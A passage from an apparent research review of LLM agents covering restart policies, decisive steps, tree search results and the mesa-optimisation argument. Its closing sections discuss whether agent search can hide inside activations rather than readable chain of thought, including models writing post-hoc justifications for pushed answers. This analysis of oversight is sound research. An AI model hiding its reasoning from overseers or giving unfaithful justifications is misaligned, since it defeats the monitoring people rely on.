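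Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found the same weakness early in runs, even when they trained probes on the agent's own activations. They also explain why published predictors look much better. For example, an agent might solve one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task the same high score, and every attempt at the second the same low score, will rank successes above failures 90% of the time, counting ties as half, even though its scores don't distinguish between attempts at the same task. They estimate that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile only when a predictor ranks attempts at the same task correctly about 84% to 93% of the time.

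Srinivasan and colleagues also used the recorded runs to simulate restarts. They cut off selected runs at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task, limiting the total tokens across both attempts. In 216 of 224 settings, continuing gave a higher success rate than restarting, at a lower average cost. For example, under a limit of 75,000 tokens, SWE-agent with a Qwen3.5 model solved 28.7% of tasks by continuing and 20.7% when the lower-scoring half of its runs restarted.

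In half of those settings, the limit was 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left too few for most new attempts to finish. But continuing also beat restarting in 111 of the 112 settings with limits of 75,000 or 100,000 tokens. A new attempt has to repeat exploration that the old one had already done, and it has fewer tokens left to finish the task.

### How both results can hold

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their controllers had different information. Shen and colleagues learned the prefix value by running the agent many times from the same point and testing the results. The predictors that Srinivasan and colleagues tested had only the record of a single run. In such a record of the Matplotlib case, searching for the wrong class looks much like searching for the right one.

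Suppose an agent solves a task half the time. A controller that can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones will replace runs that would have succeeded half the time with new attempts that succeed at most half the time, and less often if they run out of tokens. If the controller instead detects that a run's prefix value has fallen to 0.1, restarting can raise the chance of success by up to 0.4. This explanation fits the loss that Shen and colleagues found from restarting every run at step 10.

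The early checkpoint probably isn't the whole reason the predictors failed. In the main collection, 20,000 tokens was between a third and half of a typical run. If those agents lost tasks as early as the agents in the restart study did, more than half of the decisive steps had already happened by that point, but their effects didn't show in the record.

The budgets also differed. The real restarts came after seven steps on average, leaving 93 of the 100 steps, while a new attempt in the simulation with a 75,000-token limit had only 73% of the budget.

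### Keeping the earlier edits

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch an agent and stop it when failure looked likely. The same agent then restarted without its earlier conversation, but could inspect the old code edits and choose whether to apply them. The researchers thought a written summary of the first attempt would draw the agent back into the same faulty reasoning.

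They tested this with Qwen3.6-27B, which solved 66.6% of the test tasks without restarts. The table shows the results when they set the alarm to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

| | Restart from scratch | Restart with earlier edits |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted successes that ended in failure | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Interrupted failures that ended in success | 20.2% | 28.9% |
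| Final success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens used | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Out of every 100 runs, the alarm stopped about 16 that would have succeeded and 23 that would have failed. Restarting them from scratch lost between four and five successes and gained about as many. Restarting with the edits kept lost only one or two and gained between six and seven. Keeping the edits therefore had a five-point advantage, of which about three points came from losing fewer successes and two from turning more failures into successes.

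This result supports the explanation that restarts lose useful work. It doesn't contradict Srinivasan and colleagues, because each new attempt received a fresh budget and the agent used far more tokens in total. The alarm could also go off late in a run, when failure is easier to recognise. The small model could also improve its score by recognising hard tasks.

### A decisive step may need no lookahead

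A large drop shows where an agent lost much of its chance of success, but not how far ahead it would have had to look to avoid the loss. The agent in the Matplotlib run had just opened one class when it turned to the wrong one, so reading a single file better may have been enough.

The 480 independent translations described earlier can produce a cliff. If the agent has a 99.9% chance of translating each function correctly, has no tests and has made no mistakes by the halfway point, its prefix value is about 0.79. One wrong translation then drops that value to zero. The agent could have avoided this without lookahead, by reading that function more carefully.

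The choice of storage layout also produces a cliff, but for a different reason. This choice has a depth of 480 for a builder who has only the small tests as a guide. If a builder picks a layout at random and does everything else right, the prefix value starts at 0.50 and falls to zero after the wrong choice.

A deep decision can also produce almost no drop. Suppose another builder picks the right layout only once in fifty attempts. The prefix value starts at 0.02, so the wrong choice costs only 0.02, although the decision is as deep as before. The starting value already reflects how often the builder gets the choice wrong, so the drop is largest when an agent that usually chooses well happens to choose badly. (The same gap between importance and depth affects other ways of finding pivotal actions, such as the measure of influence on future states in Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), *Estimating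 the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*.)

The delay before a mistake becomes visible gives a little more evidence about depth. In the Matplotlib run, the first explicit sign of failure after the agent began editing came at step 31, 25 steps after the decisive one. Fourteen of the 17 cliffs had a sign like this, such as an error message or a failing test, a median of 22 steps after the decisive step. An agent that waits for errors would need to look about that far ahead, while one that understands the code might need to look only one step ahead. The figure of 22 is rough because some tests might also have failed after a better action.

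The effective horizon measures how much search a task needs but, unlike restarting a failed run from every step, does not identify which decision caused a particular run to fail.

### A test to separate reading from lookahead

Researchers could return an agent to the point just before its decisive step and compare three conditions, with 32 continuations in each:

1. The agent continues as before.
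2. The agent first receives a short, accurate explanation of the file it has just read, with no new facts and no advice about what to do next.
3. The agent first tries several actions for a fixed number of steps, sees the results, and then returns to choose one. This is a small version of tree search.

If the explanation restores the agent's chances, the step was decisive but didn't need deep lookahead. If the explanation doesn't help, and trials of twenty steps help but trials of one or two steps don't, the decision was deep for that agent. If neither the explanation nor the trials help, the agent may lack some knowledge or skill, or may never have proposed the right action.

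The person who writes the explanation must not know the correct fix. A note that a storage layout fails with large amounts of data would help the builder only because someone else had already done the lookahead.

For the 17 cliffs, the three conditions would take 1,632 continuations, about a tenth of the 15,576 used for the original curves, plus the trial steps in the third condition. Testing several trial lengths would take more continuations. Erosion would be harder to test, because researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several steps in each run.

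### Midway rollouts in training

Some training methods already compare actions from the same point in a run. In reinforcement learning, a critic is a model that predicts how well a run will turn out from its current state, and training favours actions that lead to better predictions. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a standard critic ranks actions correctly. They sampled several actions from the same point, played each one out several times, and compared the average results with the critic's ranking.

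In a text game about household chores and in the WebShop shopping simulation, the critic's rankings were less accurate at earlier steps, and close to random far from the end of the run. The early decisions may have been deep, but the credit-assignment problem described earlier could make the rankings inaccurate even if those decisions were easy.

Liu and colleagues trained their critic to predict the probability of success as well as the total reward. They gave each action credit for changes in that probability, in effect training on an estimated prefix-value curve. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the other training methods they compared.

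Running hundreds of continuations for every training run would take too much compute. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the points where another continuation should most reduce the critic's error. It then combines the results with the critic's prediction, which counts as one continuation. In a simple case, if the critic predicts 0.8 and three continuations all fail, the new estimate is (0.8 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.2.

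On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many rounds of searching, Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.4% correctly after this training. It scored 48.2% after GRPO, which uses only the results of complete runs, and 46.6% after VinePPO, which also uses midway rollouts but has no critic to guide them. Midway rollouts alone therefore gave no advantage here. Jiang and colleagues added both a critic and a way to choose the rollouts, so the comparison with VinePPO doesn't show which mattered more.

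Both training methods reward an agent for choosing actions that keep its chance of success high. An agent can learn to do this by reading code more accurately, so training it to avoid cliffs does not necessarily favour internal search.

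## Tree search against single-path agents

The test proposed above lets an agent try several actions, see where they lead, and go back to choose one. A tree-search agent does this throughout a task, whereas a single-path agent always continues from the result of its last action. Tree search should help with long tasks if they contain deep decisions, but most of the measured gains have possible explanations other than decision depth.

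### How the search works

Tree search adds four operations to the agent loop. The model proposes several next actions instead of one. A judge, often a language model with its own prompt, scores the state each action leads to. The search program then backs up the scores, using later results on a branch to revise the value of the action that began it. Finally, the program returns to the most promising earlier state and continues from there.

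Suppose an agent repairing the calendar library proposes two edits, one to the date parser and one to the month arithmetic. The judge scores the parser edit 0.6 and the arithmetic edit 0.5, so the search continues from the parser edit. Two follow-up actions score 0.2 and 0.1 because the tests keep failing. The parser branch now averages 0.3, so the program restores the original files and tries the arithmetic edit.

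An average means little if a branch has had only one trial. Monte Carlo tree search, the method that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero use, therefore favours actions it has rarely tried. In its basic form, it picks the action with the highest value of

V + C × √(ln N / n).

V is the action's average score, n is the number of times the search has tried the action, N is the number of visits to the state, and C sets the size of the bonus. With C at 0.5, an action that averages 0.6 over nine trials gets 0.85. An alternative that scored 0.4 in its only trial gets 1.16, so the search tries it next.

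### What a gain can show

Suppose a single-path agent solves a task 30% of the time, and a tree-search agent that follows three branches to the end solves it 50% of the time. Three independent attempts by the single-path agent would include at least one success 66% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could explain the gain if there is a way to identify a successful one. It is fairer to compare tree search with best-of-N, which runs N independent attempts and keeps the one a judge rates highest.

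A better judge can also raise the score, even if selection is greedy and the judge evaluates only the next action. An agent that gets each of five choices right 60% of the time gets all five right 8% of the time. If a judge picks the right action 80% of the time, that rises to 33%.

A gain from tree search is good evidence of decision depth only if it depends on how many steps ahead the search goes. Researchers could test this by comparing searches of one, five and twenty steps with the same judge and the same total compute. If searching one step ahead produces the whole gain, the decisions had a depth of one for that judge.

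A task may be deep even if tree search does no better than a single-path agent. For example, a search that looks ten steps ahead and scores branches by the small tests would miss the difference between the two storage layouts.

### Early agents for code and the web

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to code repair. The program stored each state of the code in a tree of commits, so it could easily return to an earlier one. A language model gave each state a score and a written explanation, and the agent read the explanation when it tried again from an earlier state. At the end, several copies of the model debated up to five candidate patches and chose one.

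The researchers added two terms to the selection formula: a bonus for states near the start of the task and a penalty that grows with depth. These made the search less likely to go deep. The search could expand each state at most three times and run for at most 100 iterations per task.

They tested five models on the 300 bugs of SWE-bench Lite:

| Model | Fixed by the base agent | Fixed with tree search | Gain in points |
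|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 4.1 |

*SWE-Search* reports an average relative improvement of 23%, calculated by dividing each gain by the new score. Dividing by the old score, as is usual, gives about 30%. The Llama result is also uncertain because another table in the paper lists it as 21.0%.

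These gains don't show how much lookahead contributed, because the search had many more chances than the base agent's single path. The judge's written comments also seem to have mattered a lot. In one case, the agent stopped after its edit to SymPy passed its tests. The judge gave the patch a low score and commented that the tests missed some cases. When the agent tried again with this comment, it wrote new tests, which failed, and then fixed the bug. Antoniades and colleagues report that many of the newly fixed bugs followed this pattern. Without the comments, the agent often repeated nearly the same actions when it returned to a state.

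The results also depended on how well the final patch was chosen. When the candidates included a correct patch, selection by the judge's scores found it 73% of the time, and selection by debate found it 84% of the time. GPT-4o would have fixed 34.0% of the bugs if it had always chosen correctly, so better selection could have added three percentage points without further search.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh and colleagues, 2024) applied best-first search to web tasks, always continuing from the state with the highest score. According to *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a prompted language model scored the states, and the program returned to an earlier page by resetting the environment and replaying the agent's actions.

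### Better choices without going back

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that gets much of the benefit of search without a tree. At each step the model proposes several actions, a trained judge scores them, and in the fastest setting the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. The method as described doesn't use later results to revise the scores of earlier actions, or return to earlier states.

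In the more general version, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to

π(a) × exp(β × u(a)),

where π(a) is the model's own probability for the action, u(a) is the judge's score and β sets how much the judge counts. Suppose the model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the judge scores them 0.2 and 0.9. With β at 2, the agent picks the second action 63% of the time, although the model preferred the first.

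Han and colleagues compared this method with a single path and with parallel attempts on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and method | Bugs fixed | Minutes per bug | Actions run in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, single path | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30B, parallel attempts | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| 30B, judged steps | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |
| 4B, single path | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4B, parallel attempts | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
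| 4B, judged steps | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |

With the larger model, judging each step fixed slightly more bugs than running several complete attempts, and used about a third as many actions. The 1.3-point lead is only six or seven bugs out of 500, so the reduction in actions is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

The agent chose greedily at run time, but its judge may have learned some lookahead in training. Han and colleagues trained the judge to rank finished runs, so its scores for early actions may reflect where such actions usually lead. The judge also relies on a list of criteria that another model writes for each bug. The formula for this list includes the project's test suite as an input. If that suite contained the benchmark's hidden tests, the criteria could have revealed part of the answer.

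### Searching through documents

*TreeFlex* lets the model direct the search itself. After each stretch of work, the agent saves its state with a short summary. The same model then reads all the summaries, chooses a saved state and writes an instruction for what to do from there. It can do this up to ten times. The model compares branches using the summaries rather than a formula that averages scores.

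Li and colleagues compared tree search with a single-path agent on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents. After reinforcement learning, a model with four billion parameters answered 48.8% correctly with tree search and 41.5% with a single path. But the tree agent made 30.4 searches and document reads per question, compared with 5.4 for the single-path agent, and generated nearly seven times as many tokens.

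Running the single-path agent five times and taking the most common answer brought its amount of searching close to the tree's, with 27.0 searches and reads in total. This got 44.0% right, 4.8 points below the tree. The tree generated about 5,700 tokens, compared with about 4,100 for the five runs together.

Part of the difference comes from how the single-path answers were combined. At least one of eight single-path runs was correct on 56.0% of questions, but the most common answer was correct on only 44.8%. The tree agent could review its proposed answers against evidence from every branch. A comparable review of the separate runs might have narrowed the gap.

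The tree agent also searched more widely. Eight single-path runs together opened only 5.3 different documents per question and found 34% of the documents containing the evidence, the same share as a single tree run. An agent that can see summaries of its earlier attempts has less reason to repeat them. This advantage over independent attempts comes from remembering what the agent has already tried rather than from looking ahead.

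The benefit was larger on medium and hard questions than on easy ones. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 92.7% on easy questions, from 28.5% to 42.0% on medium ones and from 3.9% to 13.4% on hard ones. This could be because the harder questions contain deep decisions, or just because their evidence is harder to find.

More branching didn't reliably produce better answers. Li and colleagues trained seven versions with different settings. The version that branched most did so in 83% of runs by the end of training and answered 46.7% of questions correctly. The most accurate version branched in 59% of runs. They trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

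### Search during training

*TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) uses search only during training, to find good runs for the model to learn from. The finished agent follows a single path. *TSR* is therefore an indirect test of tree search, but its experiments separate the effects of the judge and the search unusually well.

The tasks included WebShop, the shopping simulation, and FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The researchers scored moves in FrozenLake by the distance left to the goal, with a penalty for falling into a hole. In WebShop, they gave credit for milestones such as reaching a product page and for words the page shared with the request.

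The table shows how often the trained agent, a model with three billion parameters, succeeded:

| How the search built the training runs | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs, no progress score | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Progress score used to select finished runs | 55.6% | 79.2% |
| Best-scoring action at every step | 56.9% | 80.6% |
| Two further steps of lookahead before each choice | 57.0% | 82.3% |
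| Beam search, keeping the two best partial runs | 60.7% | 85.3% |

Using the progress score to select among finished runs produced more than half of the total gain on both tasks. Two steps of lookahead added only 0.1 and 1.7 points over greedy choice with the same score, which could be due to chance. Most decisions in these tasks apparently needed little lookahead when the agent had a good measure of progress. But the test may understate the value of lookahead, because the model continued each trial branch without written reasoning and may have chosen poor actions.

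Beam search beat greedy choice by 3.8 and 4.7 points. Some of this gain may come from real lookahead, because beam search keeps a second path until later results favour one of the two. But a second path also protects against a wrong score or bad luck on the ice.

*TSR* also includes a version that needs no progress score. For each candidate action, it plays the task through to the end several times and averages the task rewards, much as GORP does, except that the trained model chooses the moves. Beam search with these averages reached 59.1% on FrozenLake and 82.9% on WebShop, which is 8.1 and 9.6 points higher than best-of-N.

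This is weaker evidence for tree search than it looks, because most of the gain came from judging each action by playing it out. Greedy choice with the same averages already beat best-of-N by 6.0 and 5.9 points, and keeping several paths added only 2.1 and 3.7. Playing actions out is a form of lookahead because it examines their consequences, but it also took more compute than best-of-N. When Djuhera and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training moves and only the ordinary task reward, beam search led by 2.4 and 2.6 points.

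More search could also make training worse. On FrozenLake, keeping 20 paths lowered the success rate to 53.8%, and keeping 30 lowered it to 45.1%, below the result with no search. The selected runs differed too much from the model's normal behavior for it to learn well from them.

### Graph questions with traps

The strongest case against greedy steps comes from the graph questions in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, described earlier. Wang and colleagues gave the agent part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer. The correct path was usually two to four links long in the CWQ question set and one or two in WebQSP.

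The greedy agent followed the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept the eight partial paths with the highest total scores. The lookahead agent added up the scores over two steps before choosing. FLARE, the proposed method, used Monte Carlo tree search, three steps deep by default.

| Strategy | Took a trap on the first move | Recovered after a first error | Correct on CWQ, average |
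|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Comparing greedy choice with two-step lookahead is the most informative, because both used the same kind of step score. Looking one link further raised accuracy by 6.7 points, which is good evidence that some of these decisions were more than one step deep for that evaluator. FLARE's further 5.3 points are harder to explain because it both looked further ahead and used a different evaluator, a language model that compared whole simulated paths.

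Every trap has a high immediate score by definition, so high trap rates are expected for an agent that follows immediate scores. The rates don't measure how common traps are in other tasks.

Three propositions support the general argument. The first is the theorem described earlier, that a greedy agent can lose an arbitrarily large reward. In its proof, action a has the higher score, but only action b leads to a reward on the next move.

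The second proposition extends this to beam search. For a beam that keeps B paths, the proof uses a task with B + 1 useless actions that each score 1 and one good action that scores 0. The useless actions fill the beam, so the search drops the good one before its reward appears. A wider beam would keep the good action in this task, but would drop it in a task with enough additional useless actions.

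According to the third proposition, one step of lookahead finds the reward in the example with actions a and b. That one step counts two rewards, one for the action itself and one for the move after it. The paper's appendix defines k steps of lookahead as counting k rewards, so under that definition the agent would need two steps.

The appendix also proves that lookahead can fail in the same way if the rewards come slightly too late. With H steps in the task, k steps of lookahead and a maximum reward of R per step, the worst-case loss is at least

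R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task with 100 steps, an agent that looks three steps ahead can miss 24 full rewards. The same kind of worst-case argument therefore counts against a short search such as FLARE's as well as against greedy choice.

The experiments used a small default model to score the links, and a stronger model might score them better. The paths were also much shorter than a coding run of 100 actions, so the results show that a poor evaluator can fail even on short tasks, but they don't show that long tasks need deep search.

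The larger problem is the assumption, questioned earlier, that written reasoning is greedy. A model that writes "this link leads only to films, so I'd have to come back" has considered a later step before choosing a link.

In the paper's tests on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a single-path agent using ReAct completed 61.3% of the tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned in writing completed 77.4% without tree search. The paper describes this agent as having partial lookahead.

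### Gains at equal compute

The gains are smaller when the agent without tree search gets a comparable budget:

| Test | What was similar | Without tree search | With search or judged steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, document questions, 4B model | Searches and reads | 44.0% | 48.8% | 4.8 |
| Li and colleagues, code repair, untrained 9B model | Running time | 49.5% | 51.1% | 1.6 |
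| Han and colleagues, code repair, 30B model | Overall budget, with fewer actions for judged steps | 69.9% | 71.2% | 1.3 |
| Han and colleagues, code repair, 4B model | Overall budget, with fewer actions for judged steps | 40.2% | 40.7% | 0.5 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, FrozenLake, 3B model | Training moves | 51.0% | 53.4% | 2.4 |
| Djuhera and colleagues, WebShop, 3B model | Training moves | 73.3% | 75.9% | 2.6 |

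In the second row, the agent without a tree is FoldAgent, which gives small jobs to temporary branches and keeps only their reports. Li and colleagues found that with its original prompt, the untrained model almost never used these branches, and 96% of runs ended because the model ran out of room for its history. FoldAgent fixed 31.7% of the bugs with that prompt and 49.5%, nearly as many as *TreeFlex*, with one that asked for small, checkable jobs. Most of the tree's apparent advantage had come from managing the history better.

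After training, *TreeFlex* fixed 54.9% of the bugs and this version of FoldAgent fixed 45.2%, but this larger gap doesn't isolate the effect of search. The trained *TreeFlex* agent took almost three times as long per bug. FoldAgent's training also rewarded only runs that the agent formally ended, while the final test graded the files whether or not it had ended the run. After training, FoldAgent ended its runs more often but fixed fewer bugs overall.

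Search has a clearer advantage on the graph questions. As the token budget grew, greedy choice barely improved, and beam search and simple lookahead soon levelled off, while FLARE kept improving. Extra compute therefore does not fully explain FLARE's advantage there, although its different judge may have contributed.

The matched comparisons suggest that search is often a somewhat better use of compute than independent attempts. They don't show that coding tasks need deep lookahead. The largest gain in the table is on document questions, where wider coverage and a better final review could explain much of the improvement.

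### Pages that can't be rolled back

Every result above comes from an environment that the researchers could restore or simulate. On a live website, however, resetting the browser does not restore a shop's stock, cancel a payment or recall a message.

Replaying actions also takes time. If a search returns 20 times to pages that are five clicks deep on average, it needs 100 extra clicks. The replay may not lead to the same page, because prices, search results and other people's bookings can change between visits.

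An agent can avoid some of these problems by searching only among actions that change nothing. For example, it could compare ten flights and read the terms of each, then treat the purchase as a separate decision that it can't undo. This works less well when important information, such as whether the airline will accept a name change, appears only after the purchase.

The agent could instead use a model to predict what each action would do. This avoids the damage, but prediction errors accumulate from one page to the next. Tree search is therefore hardest to use for irreversible actions, where good predictions would be most valuable.

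### Stronger models and trained agents

If stronger models judge each step better, they should need less search. The evidence so far shows no consistent decline:

| Test | Gain with the smaller model | Gain with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Antoniades and colleagues, code repair | 4.0 (GPT-4o mini) | 5.3 (GPT-4o) |
| Wang and colleagues, CWQ, one of two agent designs | 11.2 (8B) | 12.7 (70B) |
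| Li and colleagues, document questions, before training | 7.4 (4B) | 5.7 (30B) |
| Han and colleagues, code repair | 1.8 (4B) | 7.7 (30B) |
| Djuhera and colleagues, Sokoban | 9.3 (0.5B) | 8.6 (3B) |
| Djuhera and colleagues, FrozenLake | 10.3 (0.5B) | 12.0 (3B) |

These figures compare search with a single path or with ordinary training, so they include the effect of extra compute. A larger model can benefit more because it is more likely to propose a good action for the judge to choose. None of the tests includes a current frontier model. On any fixed benchmark, the gain must eventually shrink as agents improve, because an agent that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most five percentage points.

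Training seems to reduce the need for search more clearly than model size does. Before reinforcement learning, *TreeFlex* returned to an earlier state in 43% of its coding runs and fixed 51.1% of the bugs. Afterwards, it returned in 12% of runs and fixed 54.9%. With the training data weighted differently, it returned in 25% of runs and fixed 52.1%.

In *TSR*, an agent trained on beam-search runs succeeded in WebShop 85.3% of the time without searching, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training, and it needed 5.8 turns on average instead of 6.8. The single-path agent had gained much of the benefit of search through training. The scores don't show whether it simply recognises good moves or compares possible futures itself.

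## Whether long agent tasks favour search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known reasons to expect trained agents to compare possible futures in their activations. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. If a trained network is itself an optimiser, the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser.

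Hubinger and colleagues argue from tasks that are diverse and branching, and the length of a task plays no part in their reasoning. Applying the argument to long agent tasks takes an extra claim about length, which gives three premises:

1. Long tasks need lookahead.
2. When tasks need lookahead, training favours policies that search.
3. The search takes place inside the network.

Quick tests, easy undo and modular design weaken the first premise because they let an agent choose most steps greedily. Learned intuition weakens the second because an agent that recognises a bad position need not work out what follows from it. Written reasoning and tools weaken the third because they let the search happen outside the network.

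### Diversity, simplicity and length

Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to explain when search pays. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on tuning the network for each kind of task, or on giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself whenever it meets a task. That ability costs f(x) bits. Each kind of task then receives

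(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and training should settle on the x that makes this largest.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and each bit of search ability takes ten bits of training. With five kinds of task, a network that never searches gets 200 bits for each. Using 100 bits of training for search ability lowers this to 900/5 + 10, or 190. With 50 kinds of task, the same change raises the bits for each kind from 20 to 28. At this rate, search helps once there are more than ten kinds of task.

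The formula does not include the number of steps in a task. Translating 480 functions a day for a year is long work, but it is all of one kind, so training on it does little to favour search. Training on a collection of short chess puzzles, each with a different solution, favours search much more. Long software tasks may well be diverse, but in that case their diversity favours search, rather than their length. The model also overstates the number of kinds of task because it assumes that nothing learned on one kind carries over to another, whereas repairs to two different Python libraries have a great deal in common.

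A second argument is that training tends to favour simple policies, and a general method for solving any maze has a shorter description than the list of turns for one very long maze. If this preference is strong enough, training on one such maze could produce a network that can solve any maze.

Some considerations in the 2019 paper count against search inside the network. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network in small steps that mostly have to improve it, and a partly built search procedure may be no better than none. A limit on computing time favours stored rules of thumb over search. Search code outside the network reduces the benefit of learning to search, because the network then only has to judge positions.

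### When one deep choice decides the reward

A task with 479 easy steps can still depend on a single hard step, so greedy structure is a weaker objection to the first premise than the number of steps suggests.

Suppose an agent attempts the storage task sixteen times, picking a layout at random each time and doing everything else correctly. About eight attempts succeed, and they differ from the failures only in layout. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions in successful attempts and lowers the probability of actions in failed ones. These changes roughly cancel for the easy steps, which are the same in both, so almost everything the agent learns from the sixteen attempts is about which layout to choose.

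Rare deep choices could therefore influence training far out of proportion to how often they occur. In failed coding runs, a single step can account for most of the drop in the chance of success, though some of those steps may have needed only more careful reading.

But training rewards the correct layout however the agent arrived at it. If the same choice comes up in thousands of training tasks, the agent can learn that large collections of records need the second layout. Search has an advantage only if the deep choices differ so much that no such rule carries over. In the formula, N should therefore be the number of different kinds of deep choice, which nobody knows for software. The agent must also pick the right layout some of the time, or it will have no successful attempts to learn from.

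### Many habits or one procedure

If there are many different deep choices, the network needs space to store intuition about each, while one search procedure could serve them all. This is a good reply to the claim that learned intuition makes search unnecessary. The procedure can be short, as the maze example shows.

To search, though, a network also has to predict where each action leads. A few rules are enough for this in a maze, but software requires a lot of knowledge about programming languages, libraries, hardware and the people who will use the program. For a network starting from nothing, a general search procedure might therefore save little complexity. A language model has already learned much of that knowledge from predicting text before it is trained as an agent, so it may have little left to learn before it can search. The simplicity argument is therefore stronger for language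 models than for a network that has to learn everything from the task.

So far, the planning that researchers have found inside language models looks more like a collection of separate mechanisms than a single general one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3's planning abilities are piecemeal, with one mechanism for choosing between "a" and "an" and another for rhymes. A model may learn to plan in the cases where planning most reduces its training error.

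*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models could learn to find paths through graphs within a single pass through the network when training rewarded only the final answer. Tiny transformers (the type of network behind current language models) discovered strategies with up to three internal steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. Strategies learned on problems of up to five steps still worked on problems of up to eight. Discovering a strategy was therefore harder than carrying it out, which is consistent with the concern that a partly learned search procedure earns no reward.

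Training may also have easier improvements to make first. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models as agents in a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles and in the WebShop shopping simulation. Linear probes were trained on the models' activations to identify which available action was better. In 34% to 58% of the grid positions, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In WebShop, the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%.

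The probes learned from correct answers, so they may have extracted information that the models couldn't use. But when Luo and colleagues used a probe to decide when to adjust Qwen2.5-32B's activations, the model's average WebShop reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The adjustment that worked best came from natural differences between good and bad options rather than from the probe's own direction. If agents already contain an estimate of which action is better, training can raise their reward by giving that estimate more influence over the choice. This would improve the greedy step but leave open how the network produced the estimate, which could itself involve some lookahead.

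Hanna and Ameisen give one reason to expect agent training to put more pressure on a model to plan ahead than ordinary text prediction does. A model learning to predict existing text is given the correct word after each prediction, even if it failed to prepare for that word. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Cheap predictions and written search

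An agent can use tools to test a choice, but some tests are expensive. The three-day training run described earlier would cost about $37,000, while a good prediction of its result would take a model seconds. In tasks like this, a reward that takes costs into account would favour predicting the result over running the test. Even in ordinary bug fixing, where tests cost little, strong agents did about as well when they couldn't run any code.

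Search involves predicting several results and comparing them, so predicting one result isn't yet search. Even when an experiment is expensive, the predictions don't have to stay in the activations. A few pages of written reasoning cost almost nothing compared with $37,000. Expensive experiments therefore favour thinking before acting, whether in the activations or in writing.

Rules that discourage written reasoning would favour search in the activations over search in text. If developers penalise long reasoning during training, for example to save computing time, an agent that can compare options without writing them down has an advantage over one that can't. An agent with better intuition also has an advantage, and training may produce better intuition more easily than internal search.

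The other reply to the third premise is that written reasoning can itself count as learned search. If a trained model writes down three designs, works out the consequences of each and picks the best, it follows a procedure that no programmer wrote. The model together with its text fits the definition of an optimiser quite well, because both the objective and the comparison come from what the model learned. Hubinger and colleagues list the ability to store intermediate results as something that makes learned search more likely, and a chain of thought provides that ability. Written reasoning is therefore a poor reason to expect less learned search, though it is a good reason to expect that people will be able to read the search.

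How much protection this gives depends on whether the model makes its decision in the text. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models pushed towards a wrong answer often wrote a chain of thought that justified it. The answer must have influenced the model before the justification appeared. On harder problems, however, models do rely on the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems when the researchers erased the chain of thought.

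The structure of transformers helps explain the loss. A transformer computes each token by passing activations through a fixed number of layers. It can look back at the activations from earlier tokens, but it has to write a finished result down before it can send that result through all the layers again. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit, the length of the longest computation a network can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. A long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. A search that examines many branches in parallel could need fewer sequential steps, so the limit restricts deep internal search more than wide internal search.

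### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

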